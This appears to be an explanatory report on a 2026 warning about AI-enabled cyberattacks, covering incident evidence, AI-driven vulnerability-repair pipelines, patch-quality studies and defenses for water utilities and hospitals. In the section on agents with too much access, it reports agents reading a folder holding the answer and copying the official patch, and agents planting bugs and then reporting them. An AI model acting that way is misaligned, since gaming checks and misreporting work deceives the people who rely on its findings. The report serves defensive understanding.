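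Three weeks later, in a post on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). This is the clearest official support for the letter's forecast so far. It doesn't necessarily contradict the review, because the review's figures end in August, and AI-assisted attacks could have multiplied from a very low level without changing the total much. But the agency gave no number for the rise, so outsiders can't tell whether it was 20 percent or tenfold.

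The post also explains how the attacks work, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents through an attack. Developers originally built them for red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems as a test. Attackers connect a framework to a cheap open-weight model, or to a closed model through an illegal reseller, and use it to attack many targets at once. The most prominent framework is ARTEX.

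Brockman's argument leaves out these frameworks, which may explain the timing better than the models do. GLM-5.2 came out in June, but the NCSC dates the rise from September. An unskilled attacker needs software around a model to use it, and that software is spreading quickly. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency found that the number of freely available AI attack tools had nearly doubled since October, although this figure doesn't measure attacks.

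#### Cases in which investigators confirmed AI use

Switzerland has the most precise count. According to The Hacker News, the head of the country's cybersecurity agency said on 26 November that the agency had confirmed five attacks by AI agents, the first in Switzerland. Four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and the attackers got into two of them without causing major disruption.

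Five is a small number and probably too low. The victims came forward voluntarily, all within a few days, so others may have kept quiet or noticed nothing. The agency has not named the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were, so outsiders cannot easily check its conclusion that agents were responsible.

In the same week, Italy's national incident response team reported larger attacks but gave less detail. According to The Hacker News' paraphrase, agents broke into "a large number" of systems within a few hours in cases the team observed itself. The agents changed tactics within seconds and combined software flaws with stolen passwords and careless settings.

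Other cases are less detailed. Martin wrote that ARTEX was reportedly behind an October breach at the European Commission, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The US agencies' August advisory, published nine days before the letter, described AI-generated scripts aimed at industrial controllers.

These cases show that attackers now use AI agents against real organizations, including infrastructure operators, and that such attacks don't come only from AI companies' own test models. Brockman was right about that, but the cases don't show that these attacks are a large share of the total.

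#### Figures that leave AI's role open

Other reports connect AI to attacks more loosely. In October, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) gave a figure that would settle the question if "linked" meant that AI had done part of the work in each attack. But the word could also cover a gang known to use AI for something else, or a phishing email that merely looks machine-written. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Swiss agency's announcement of its first five cases a month later, unless the two counts measured very different things. The agency counted attacks by agents, a much stricter test than a link to AI.

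The strict count is also biased toward attacks that are easy to detect. The NCSC says that the current frameworks are "noisy", meaning that they try so many things that defenders easily notice them. Investigators may miss a more careful agent, and they will also miss attacks in which a person used AI to write the code and then ran it by hand. Part of the recorded rise may come from investigators learning what to look for, since the agencies have now published the names of the tools.

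#### More attacks or better ones

The letter predicted that attacks would become more widespread and more sophisticated, but the evidence for greater sophistication is weaker. The NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' advantages are speed, thoroughness and low cost.

Whether these attacks count as sophisticated depends somewhat on the definition. In the Italian cases, agents adapted within seconds and combined several weaknesses, which used to take a skilled person, but the individual techniques are old. Brockman's prediction about the typical attacker had not come true by late November either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used previously unknown flaws, but the attackers that the NCSC describes were still using forgotten passwords and unprotected interfaces.

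It is also unclear whether the defenders' head start is helping. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC who co-wrote the November post, recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defenses aren't yet reliable enough. The agency is more hopeful in its annual review, where it argues that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who control their own systems and can change them, provided that they invest. Both could be right, since Chismon was talking about the near future. But the letter is also about the near future, and a head start is of little use to an organization that can't yet trust the tools it is supposed to use.

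### What would confirm or refute the forecast

Several measures already have a starting value from before or around the time of the letter:

| Measure | Starting value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nationally significant incidents in the UK | 80 in the year to 31 August 2026 | One country; includes attacks without AI |
| Attacks reported to the NCSC | 1,831 in the same year | Also rises if more victims report |
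| Growth in intrusions seen by CrowdStrike | About 4 percent in the year to June 2026 | Its own customers only; new counting method |
| Average breakout time (how long intruders need to move from the first machine to others) | 29 minutes in 2025 | Measures speed, not the number of attacks |
| Lag of open-weight models | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 | Measures ability, not attacks |
| Share of incidents in which investigators found AI use | None | Depends on what investigators look for |

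The missing value in the last row is the most important one. Suppose an agency handles 100 incidents a year and finds AI use in ten of them. The next year it again handles 100 but finds AI use in 60. AI-enabled attacks would be six times as common, and the signatories could say they were right, but the public would be no worse off because attackers would only have changed tools. To detect a real increase in danger, an agency would have to publish both the total and the share involving AI, using the same definition each year.

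If both the total and the share involving AI rose sharply by the autumn of 2027, that would strongly support the forecast. If the total stayed flat while the share rose, the forecast would be true but would hardly justify an emergency. If investigators looked for AI and rarely found it, the forecast would be wrong.

The letter's wording would allow the signatories to dispute even that last result. OpenAI and the other signatories don't say how many attacks would count as "far more," how many there were in August, when "the coming months" end, or what counts as an AI-enabled attack. If attacks don't increase, they could say that defenders listened to the warning. That might be true, since a good warning can prevent what it predicts, but with that explanation available, a quiet year wouldn't count against them.

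The deadline also tends to move, and it never passes if an official renews the same phrase every few months. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, signed the Five Eyes statement in June. On 3 November, more than four months later, he again put the danger "in the coming months" and spoke of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (quoted in Woollacott, 2026, *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*). This isn't quite a postponement, because the June statement was about what models could do and Horne's November warning was about the number of incidents.

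The NCSC makes more careful forecasts in its formal assessments. Its earlier assessment of AI and cyber threats up to 2027 used a fixed scale on which each term, such as "realistic possibility", stands for a range of probabilities. The NCSC's annual review says it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. That forecast has an event, a date and a degree of confidence, so anyone can check it in 2028, though a single attack would make it true.

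The agency's forecasts can also place threats too far in the future. In June, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, it expected attackers to be using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. By November it was describing AI agents that exploited familiar weaknesses across multiple sectors. This may not yet count as "at scale", but it suggests that the signatories were right to warn about "the coming months".

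The signatories could have stated their warning as a forecast that could be proved wrong. For example, they could have predicted that the NCSC would record at least 160 nationally significant incidents in the year to 31 August 2027, twice as many as the year before, and that investigators would find AI agents involved in at least half of them. These numbers are arbitrary, and a signatory might prefer others.

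## What every organization is asked to do

Most of what the signatories ask of every organization is ordinary good practice, which the NCSC said in November would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. In the letter, OpenAI and the other signatories put these tasks into one paragraph and don't say which comes first. As a procedure, they look roughly like this:

1. Put a senior manager in charge and free people from other work.
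2. List the organization's systems and who is responsible for each.
3. Search the systems for weaknesses.
4. Rank the weaknesses by how much harm an attacker could do with them.
5. Fix the worst ones, or put compensating controls around systems that can't be patched yet.
6. Test each fix after installation.
7. Set a stricter standard for new software, including purchased and AI-written code.

The signatories don't mention the inventory in step 2, but the other steps are hard to do without one.

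### Leaders and the inventory

A chief executive can announce that cyber defense now comes before almost everything else without changing anybody's work. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a set of slides published after the letter, says leaders should stop or postpone less important projects, name an executive sponsor and a delivery lead, and require evidence that fixes work. If employees can't name a project that the company paused, it probably hasn't put the new priority into practice.

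In the playbook's six-week schedule, repairs to the most urgent weaknesses begin in the first week, alongside the inventory. This makes sense because staff usually know of some dangerous faults already. But an organization that never finishes its inventory will leave forgotten servers unpatched. A useful inventory links each system that outsiders can reach to its code and to the team that can change it.

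### OpenAI's security sprint

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the best-documented attempt at the whole procedure, a sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest cyber models to look for weaknesses across more than 100 service areas. OpenAI is turning the sprint into a permanent operation, the "Defense Factory", in which agents do most of the routine work.

Agents first build an inventory and scan the code. They then try to reproduce each suspected weakness on a running copy of the system that the company creates for the test and then discards. Confirmed weaknesses go to the team that owns the system. An agent drafts a patch and tests it, a person reviews it, and after installation a separate test checks whether the weakness is gone. OpenAI calls this retest "proposed" in one passage but says in another that it expanded such checks after a small trial,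 so it is unclear how much of the retesting is in place.

On the first day, teams closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues. They were also collecting existing findings into a shared backlog, so some of the 53 were probably problems that staff already knew about. If so, the number is better evidence of what a company can do when it stops other work than of what AI can find.

OpenAI identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5 percent on a running system. The false-positive rate after that test was 0.81 percent, and the company rolled back 0.53 percent of fixes. OpenAI reported these figures about its own systems, and it sells the tools that produced them.

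### A backlog of 1,000 findings

Suppose a company has 1,000 findings and gets the same results as OpenAI. OpenAI doesn't say what each percentage is a share of, so this calculation assumes that each rate applies to the findings left after the previous stage.

| Stage | OpenAI's rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 37% | 630 findings left |
| Reproduce on a running system | 19.5% | 123 reproduced |
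| Remove remaining false positives | 0.81% | 1 removed, 122 left |
| Send to an owner who accepts | 90.6% | About 110 accepted, 12 without an owner |
| Install fixes and roll back the bad ones | 0.53% | Fewer than 1 of 122 rolled back |

The last row assumes that the company eventually finds owners for the other 12. The result depends heavily on what the 19.5 percent is a share of. If it is a share of the original 1,000, the company would reproduce 195 findings instead of 123.

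The 507 findings that nobody could reproduce deserve more attention than the single false positive. Many are false alarms, but others may be real weaknesses that did not appear because the test copy lacked a service or a setting. OpenAI ran into this problem and had to learn to distinguish a finding that did not reproduce from a test that did not run properly. If one in ten of the 507 were real, about 51 weaknesses would go unfixed. The 0.81 percent figure does not measure these misses, because it covers only errors among findings that passed the test or, on another common definition, harmless findings that the test wrongly confirmed.

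Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company's AI scanning system found 20,799 candidate vulnerabilities, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Findings from another scanner brought the pool to 13,841. Cloudflare removed 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as misfiled or low-risk, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

Duplicates made up 39 percent of Cloudflare's pool and 37 percent of OpenAI's, so a rate of nearly 40 percent seems believable for large companies. But at Cloudflare's rates, 1,000 raw candidates would leave about 300 to repair, more than twice as many as at OpenAI's. The companies started with different kinds of findings, and Cloudflare's total includes many bugs that an attacker on the internet couldn't exploit. A company planning its staffing should probably allow for between 100 and 300 repairs for every 1,000 candidates.

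### More reports than staff can check

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that most AI-written reports used to be nonsense, but now they are good and there are a lot of them. Many are duplicates, few include a fix, and each takes hours to days to assess.

At four hours each, the 630 distinct findings in the example would take one person 63 working weeks to check. If agents first reproduced what they could, the remaining 123 would take about 12 weeks. This saving is most of the benefit of automated testing.

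Open-source projects often can't patch weaknesses as fast as they are reported. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the weaknesses that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent of those valid, so at this stage the shortage of reviewers was a bigger problem than false alarms. Anthropic had reported 5,087 weaknesses to 680 projects, which had patched 629, or about 12 percent. The share will probably rise, since patches take time and some reports were only days old.

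By contrast, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which covers the company's help for open-source projects, reports that frontier models produce many false positives. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits therefore check every finding by hand before it reaches a project.

A team is overloaded if its oldest unread report gets older every week, and more scanning will only make the backlog longer. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by an Anthropic model. Most organizations can't do that, so they have to rank findings strictly and scan no faster than they can repair. The pressure may ease, because Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the volume of patches has peaked.

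#### Ranking and ownership

Many companies rank security bugs by a standard severity score and give every "high" one the same deadline. Cloudflare also checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in the running system. A severe bug in a program that outsiders can't reach may be less urgent than a moderate one on the login page. In Cloudflare's example of 80 bugs, about ten are urgent enough to patch within five days, and the others follow over 15 to 20 days.

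Fixes can also be delayed because a finding has no clear owner. The people who built the system may have left, or two teams may each think it belongs to the other. OpenAI at first had people look up the right team, and it reached a 90.6 percent acceptance rate for assignments only after giving agents better ownership records. If a report keeps moving between teams, or is assigned to someone who hasn't replied, the executive sponsor should decide who fixes it. If nobody will claim the system, switching it off may be the best fix.

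### Cheap models for most of the search

The signatories recommend "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and frontier models for the hardest problems. This is because the cost of a search grows with the amount of code, while most weaknesses are familiar, such as an old component or a missing permission check. A company that scans everything with the most expensive model may run out of money before it covers half its systems.

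Some evidence suggests that cheaper models can do this work. APNIC's *finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open-weight model GLM 5.1 found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 18 years. The model worked inside a program that divided the search into stages and recorded the results. The researcher then used one of Anthropic's Claude tools for a guided manual analysis of how an attacker might exploit the flaw. The signatories recommend roughly this division of labor, though one success doesn't show how many flaws GLM missed.

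Gatti's *cve bench* found no statistically significant difference in repairs between expensive models and cheaper ones in the same family, although the expensive ones cost up to 12 times as much per run. The test may have been too small to reveal a difference.

Repeating a search for bugs may help more than buying a stronger model. Cloudflare found that a single run of its first, simpler scanner caught only about half the bugs found by several runs combined, and that different models found different bugs. It now uses one model to find weaknesses and another to judge them. Its full scans can take hours, so it runs them periodically and recommends smaller, cheaper systems for checking each code change.

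A company could start by using a cheap model everywhere and pass to a more capable model only what the cheap one can't resolve, such as a suspected flaw it can't reproduce or an attack that combines weaknesses in several programs. To use the most restricted cyber models, the company must apply to a trusted access program.

### Whether AI-written fixes work

Companies usually roll back a fix because it broke something, so OpenAI's rollback rate of 0.53 percent does little to show that the fixes closed the weaknesses they targeted. A fix that leaves the weakness open can stay in place for years without anyone complaining. Independent tests suggest that such fixes are common.

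The most pessimistic result comes from 1Password, another signatory. Its *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) analyzed 6,080 patches that two AI models wrote for six recently disclosed flaws. Only 26 percent closed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1 percent closed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Clean fixes rose to 31 percent when the models received only correct guidance and fell to 15 percent when they received wrong guidance.

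These percentages don't apply to routine repairs, because 1Password chose flaws that required changes in several places. In October it also acknowledged that its settings, such as cost limits, may have limited the models' performance. The study is still a useful warning about the most serious flaws, which may be the ones companies most want to fix quickly.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used a broader set of 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, stopped the known exploit with 90.2 percent of its patches, but 32.7 percent of those patches failed a test that the software's developers had written for the bug. At the same rates, 110 of the 122 first-draft repairs in the backlog example would stop the known attack, and about 36 of those 110 would fail the developers' test.

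Failing that test doesn't always mean that the hole is still open. In one example, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the numbers between two values crashed when one value was an empty list. A patch that rejected every mixture of types would stop the crash, but it would also break working programs, because the function is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral stored as text. The project's existing tests would not reveal the problem. Opus 4.7 still scored 60.7 percent on the developers' tests, compared with 43.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.0, an older model, so a newer model can be worth paying for in difficult repairs.

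Human reviewers find differences between patches that automated tests miss. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) compared its own repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's Codex. Automated tests could not show which was better, but experts who didn't know which tool had written which patch preferred Kumushi's in 68 of 144 cases and Codex's in 39, and rated the other 37 equal. Kumushi more often repaired the cause of a flaw, while Codex more often suppressed the symptom.

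A fix should therefore count as verified only if the original attack and variations of it fail and normal functions still work. For important systems, someone who knows the code should also read the patch. Verifying a patch this way takes more work than writing it. In 1Password's study, generating and automatically testing a patch cost $2 to $3 on average, but that didn't include confirming that the flaw was closed.

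### Patches that nobody installs

Merging a patch adds it to the main copy of the code but does not install it on the machines that run the software. During its sprint, OpenAI found in follow-up checks that some merged fixes had not reached all its systems. It considered reopening such cases automatically but kept that feature off because a fix still waiting for its scheduled installation would look like a failure.

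The same gap exists in software that companies get from others. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", in which a project has fixed a flaw in its main code but not in a released version. A customer using that version can install every available update and still have the flaw.

In open-source projects, a merged patch can help attackers, since anyone can read it and see where the weakness was. Anil Madhavapeddy has argued that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). Projects should therefore quickly release the security fixes they merge, and users should install them as soon as they can.

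But installing patches in a hurry can also go wrong. In mid-November, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA all had outages within about a week. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reported that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused system failures, but it is less clear how much they contributed to that week's outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) attributed the problems to a mix of routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions, and Microsoft partly blamed a server upgrade.

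The usual compromise is to install a patch on a few machines first, watch them, and keep the old version ready to restore. To check whether the work is finished, a manager can ask which version each machine is running and whether the original attack still works on it, because the number of closed tickets doesn't show either.

### Least privilege and defense in depth

No search finds every weakness, so the signatories also want organizations to limit what an intruder can do after getting in. One way is least privilege, which means giving each person, program and agent only the permissions needed for its task. An online shop's newsletter program, for example, needs customers' email addresses but not their card numbers. If it can't read the card numbers, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to steal them.

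Defense in depth means having several protections, so that one failure isn't enough to cause a disaster. Suppose three protections each stop nine out of ten attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if one administrator's password can switch off all three, an attacker who steals it faces no protection. This is why Brockman wrote that OpenAI was designing systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once.

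Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* (2026) argues that the architecture around a flaw matters more than the speed of the patch. Cloudflare sells such architecture, but the argument is reasonable when new flaws appear faster than anyone can fix them. Hendrix and Faler noted that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

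#### Agents with too much access

The agents that search for weaknesses need limits too. In an early version of their test, Le and colleagues let an agent run with full administrator rights. When they recreated that setup, the agent's first six actions all involved a folder that also held the correct answer, and it then produced a patch identical to the official one. In a company, the same mistake could give an agent access to passwords or customer records. Cloudflare saw agents edit a program to make their own attack work, then report the bug they had created. It now requires each attack to succeed against the original code.

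An agent's activity log may show warning signs, such as opening files or contacting systems that had nothing to do with its task. If agents share an administrator's account, the log may not show who did what. OpenAI says it decided how much work to give agents separately from how much to let them change. Scanning 1,000 files well is not enough reason to let an agent edit them.

### Purchased and AI-written code

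Repairs won't reduce the backlog if new software adds weaknesses just as quickly. AI coding tools may be making this worse. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) cites a Linux Foundation report finding that such tools increase "security debt", the known problems that developers have put off fixing.

The signatories ask for a higher standard but don't define one. Brockman suggests having agents check every change for login mistakes, exposed passwords and unsafe components before developers merge it. For AI-written code, it seems wise to have a different model review it, as Cloudflare does for its findings, and to have a person approve changes to login or payment systems. A company buying software can ask how quickly the supplier releases security fixes and how long it will support the product. If the standard is working, later scans should find fewer weaknesses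 in new code than in old code.

### First steps for a small firm

A firm with ten employees doesn't need a Defense Factory. Brockman's personal website is a better model. The AI found that outsiders could forge emails from Brockman's address, that the site used an insecure version of a common component, and that some of its traffic was unencrypted. Many small firms probably have similar problems. But a firm should start by giving the model less access than Brockman did:

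1. Name one person to lead the work, and list the firm's website, email, payment and file-storage accounts.
2. Remove former employees' access, require a second login step, and turn on automatic updates.
3. Make a backup that an intruder in the main system can't delete, and try restoring it.
4. Give an ordinary AI model read-only access to the website's code and settings, and ask for the five most serious problems with evidence for each.
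5. Have whoever maintains the site fix those five, then test them again before asking for more.

The first three steps don't require AI and will probably prevent more harm than the scan. Asking for only five problems keeps the list short enough for a contractor to finish.

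## Defending water plants and hospitals that cannot patch quickly

A water plant can't let the computers that run its pumps install updates and restart automatically, because a failed restart could cut off a town's water. For such systems, the letter recommends compensating controls instead of an immediate patch.

### Equipment that runs for decades

Most of these computers are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial machines that run equipment directly. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* compares them to a household thermostat, which reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off. A water utility's controllers read tank levels, pressure and water chemistry, and operate pumps, valves and alarms.

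Patrick Gillespie of the security firm GuidePoint told NPR that much of the technology in industrial plants is decades old, whereas a company might replace an office laptop after five years (*Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, McLaughlin, 2026). Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, told McLaughlin that the controllers in these plants "can't be updated on demand". The manufacturer has to certify the fix, the operator may have to stop the plant to install it, and for some devices no fix exists.

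Water plants run day and night, so operators save these changes for planned stoppages. Even then, an update to firmware (the software built into a device) can be incompatible with other companies' equipment, and operators can't easily go back to the old version, as Paganini (2026) warned in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*. A utility that can't undo a bad fix is left with a pump that doesn't work, whereas an online service can usually undo one, as OpenAI did in its security sprint.

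### Medical devices

Infusion pumps, patient monitors and scanners are harder for hospitals to patch than office computers. The maker usually has to test an update on the device before a hospital can install it, because a faulty update could change a dose or a reading. Staff then have to take the device out of use. If it is the hospital's only CT scanner, they must postpone scans or send patients elsewhere. Scanners are also expensive, so hospitals often keep them after their operating systems have stopped receiving updates.

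A water plant operator can open a valve by hand, but a CT scan requires a working scanner, so a hospital needs a spare machine or an arrangement with a neighboring hospital. Hospitals can more easily update some equipment in stages, however. A hospital with 200 infusion pumps can update ten at a time, whereas a small water plant may have a single controller for its only treatment line.

### The August warning about Siemens controllers

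Eight days before the letter, the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that attackers were using AI against Siemens S7 industrial controllers. NSA (2026) and Siemens date the advisory to 19 August, but SiliconANGLE dated it a day earlier and named only three of the five agencies.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), by NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, lists the most targeted sectors as manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. Health care is not on the list. The attackers used AI to write attack scripts from public information and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies believe AI "dramatically" reduced the skill and time this took.

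The agencies described the activity as reconnaissance and capability development, meaning the attackers were studying their targets and testing their tools. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, contrasts this with "confirmed destructive attacks", of which the advisory reports none. But the attackers had altered data on some controllers, and the agencies thought the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later.

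The advisory is good evidence that attackers are interested in using AI against industrial systems, but it gives little idea of the scale. The agencies named no attacker and did not say how many controllers the attackers had reached or how investigators knew that AI had written the scripts. Siemens, which has an interest in reassuring its customers, described a "potential active threat", while the agencies said the threat was not theoretical.

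### The July attacks on water systems

By then, attackers had disrupted American water systems. On a Monday morning in late July, an operator in Braham, Minnesota, found that the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. Workers took the plant offline, and the city asked its roughly 1,700 residents to save water while it drew on a storage tank. Restoring the flow by hand took a couple of hours, McLaughlin reported.

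Attackers had targeted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. Maple Plain, a town in the state, briefly declared an emergency. Clayton County, near Atlanta, told residents to boil their water after a pump station failed. There were also outages in New Jersey and Michigan.

FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), issued on 30 July, confirmed incidents in at least seven states. The intruders locked operators out of controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. Some utilities lost pressure and others had flooding. Pressure loss is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. A same-day alert from CISA (2026) reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Utility officials said the water remained safe to drink, according to American University.

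CISA later said that attackers had targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector during July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. CBS News's *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites unnamed sources for its count of states. The think tank CSIS wrote in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that the attacks had "impacted" 100 municipalities. If CSIS took that number from CISA, it misread the figure. One town can have several exposed systems, and eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* points out that CISA counted targets, not successful breaches.

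#### Who was responsible

Most suspicion fell on Iran, which was at war with the United States, but by 27 August the US government had not publicly blamed anyone. CSIS reported, however, that President Trump blamed Democratic officials in Minnesota and that Governor Tim Walz rejected the accusation.

Iran was an obvious suspect because seven agencies had already blamed an Iranian-affiliated group for a campaign that had disrupted controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The agencies last updated that document on 22 July, a few days before the Minnesota attacks, so it can't be evidence about them. The Rockwell controllers it lists are also different models from those in the July notice.

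An unnamed expert told McLaughlin that intelligence linked the July attacks to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. McLaughlin wrote on 12 August that nobody had claimed responsibility, but CSIS says that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to the Guard, did. The claim may have come after McLaughlin's article. It isn't strong evidence, because CSIS also notes that Iranian groups exaggerate what they have done. Iran is probably the best guess, but the public evidence is circumstantial.

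#### Whether the attackers used AI

Neither the FBI and EPA's notice nor CISA's alert mentions AI. CSIS judged the attacks basic and opportunistic, relying on weaknesses such as default passwords, which attackers can exploit without a frontier model. Nobody has shown publicly that AI played a part, but it can't be ruled out, since both agency documents came out within days of the attacks and investigators may not have known yet.

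An unknown attacker used commercial AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude, for much of the work in a January 2026 intrusion at a Mexican water utility, according to Dragos findings summarized in WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). Claude identified the utility's control-system interface as a valuable target without being explicitly asked to look for one, but its attempts to log in failed. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT models.

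The attacker in the best-documented case of AI use did not get into the control system, and nobody has shown that AI was involved in the attacks that interrupted water service. The signatories are right that water plants are at risk, but the July attacks are evidence of weak defenses, not of the AI-enabled attacks the signatories predict.

### The "glacial" pace of repair

John Gallagher of Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that the letter "misses reality" in its expectation that defenders will gain from finding old flaws first, because in operational technology "the current pace of remediation is glacial." Operators have to negotiate each shutdown and coordinate interdependent devices and programs, and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive.

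A simple calculation supports Gallagher's objection. Suppose a plant stops for maintenance every six months, and the manufacturer needs two months to certify a fix. A flaw found at a random time would stay open for five months on average, with two months for certification and an average of three more until the next stoppage. At worst, it would stay open for eight months. Open-weight models lag frontier models by four to seven months, so even if the plant began searching for flaws with a new frontier model on the day it was released, attackers could have a similar model by the time the plant had fixed the average flaw.

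Faster discovery of vulnerabilities could put a water plant at greater risk for a time, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix while the plant waits months to install that fix.

The signatories ask security companies to work with manufacturers and system integrators (the contractors who install and connect industrial equipment) on patches and interim guidance. This could shorten certification. But even if certification were instant, the average flaw in this example would stay unpatched for three months, because the plant stops only twice a year.

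Gallagher's objection is convincing about repair, but a finding can help a plant before it can patch. If the plant learns in November that a controller has a serious flaw, it can make the controller much harder for attackers to reach that week, even if the patch has to wait until April.

### Protections that don't require a stoppage

Donald McFarlane, an advisory board member at the security company Xcape, gave a useful list of such protections in CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*. McFarlane wanted to know that utilities had paid for these basics before governments spent public money on AI:

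- **Controllers off the public internet.** An attacker abroad can't log in to a machine that doesn't answer. In July, many of the controllers had a direct connection to a cellular modem, with no firewall in between, as Paganini (2026) explained in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*.
- **Secure remote access.** Staff and contractors connect through a gateway that checks who they are, ideally with a second login step, and records what they do.
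- **Segmented networks.** If an office employee opens a malicious email, the intruder should not be able to get from that computer to the pumps.
- **Backups.** A clean copy of a controller's program doesn't keep anyone out, but it shortens the repair.
- **A named owner.** Someone has to be responsible for the security of the system, including the parts a contractor installed.

Taking the controllers off the internet would have prevented the July attacks as the agencies describe them. It would also hinder attackers who use AI, because the Siemens advisory warns mainly about controllers exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. A utility's first steps are therefore much the same whether or not AI was involved in July.

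None of this removes the flaw. A contractor's infected laptop could still carry an attacker past the gateway, and the gateway's own software has flaws too. But a utility can usually restart a gateway without stopping the water, so adding one moves much of the urgent patching off a machine that has to keep running.

Hospitals can use similar protections. An infusion pump may need to contact one hospital server and nothing else, so the network can block all its other connections. The hospital can check this by trying to reach a pump from an ordinary office computer, but it should use a spare pump, not one attached to a patient.

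### A small utility with two stoppages a year

A hypothetical utility serves 3,000 people with one treatment plant, six pump stations, two operators and a contractor who maintains the controllers. It stops for maintenance in April and October. In early November, a scan finds a serious flaw in its controllers. The manufacturer has a fix for most of them, but two are too old for it.

| When | Measure | How to verify it |
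|---|---|---|
| This week | Name one person responsible for the controllers' security | The operators and the contractor all give the same name |
| This week | Visit every site and list its controllers and modems | The number of cellular modems matches the SIM cards on the phone bill |
| This week | Disconnect the controllers from the public internet | Someone outside the utility tries to reach each one and fails |
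| This week | Replace default passwords | The old passwords no longer work |
| This week | Save a clean copy of each controller's program | The contractor compares it with a trusted version and loads it onto a spare controller |
| This week | Practice running the pumps by hand | The operators keep the pressure normal for an hour without the controllers |
| Within a month | Restore remote access through a gateway | A login without the second step fails, and so does a direct connection to a controller |
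| Within a month | Separate the controllers from the office network | An office computer can't reach any of them |
| April stoppage | Install the fix, after trying it on the spare | Each controller shows the new version, and its pumps, alarms and emergency shutdown work |
| October stoppage | Replace the two old controllers | The old ones have no power or network connection |

The visits in the second row are necessary because operators, vendors or contractors may have installed modems that nobody recorded. CISA warned that even utilities with good security might miss these modems, since routine scans don't always include them.

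Disconnecting the controllers removes the remote access that lets one employee at a small utility watch a distant pump or receive an alarm at night. If visiting each of the six stations instead takes half an hour, including the drive, two rounds a day would take six hours, which is most of one operator's working day. The utility therefore can't put off the gateway for long.

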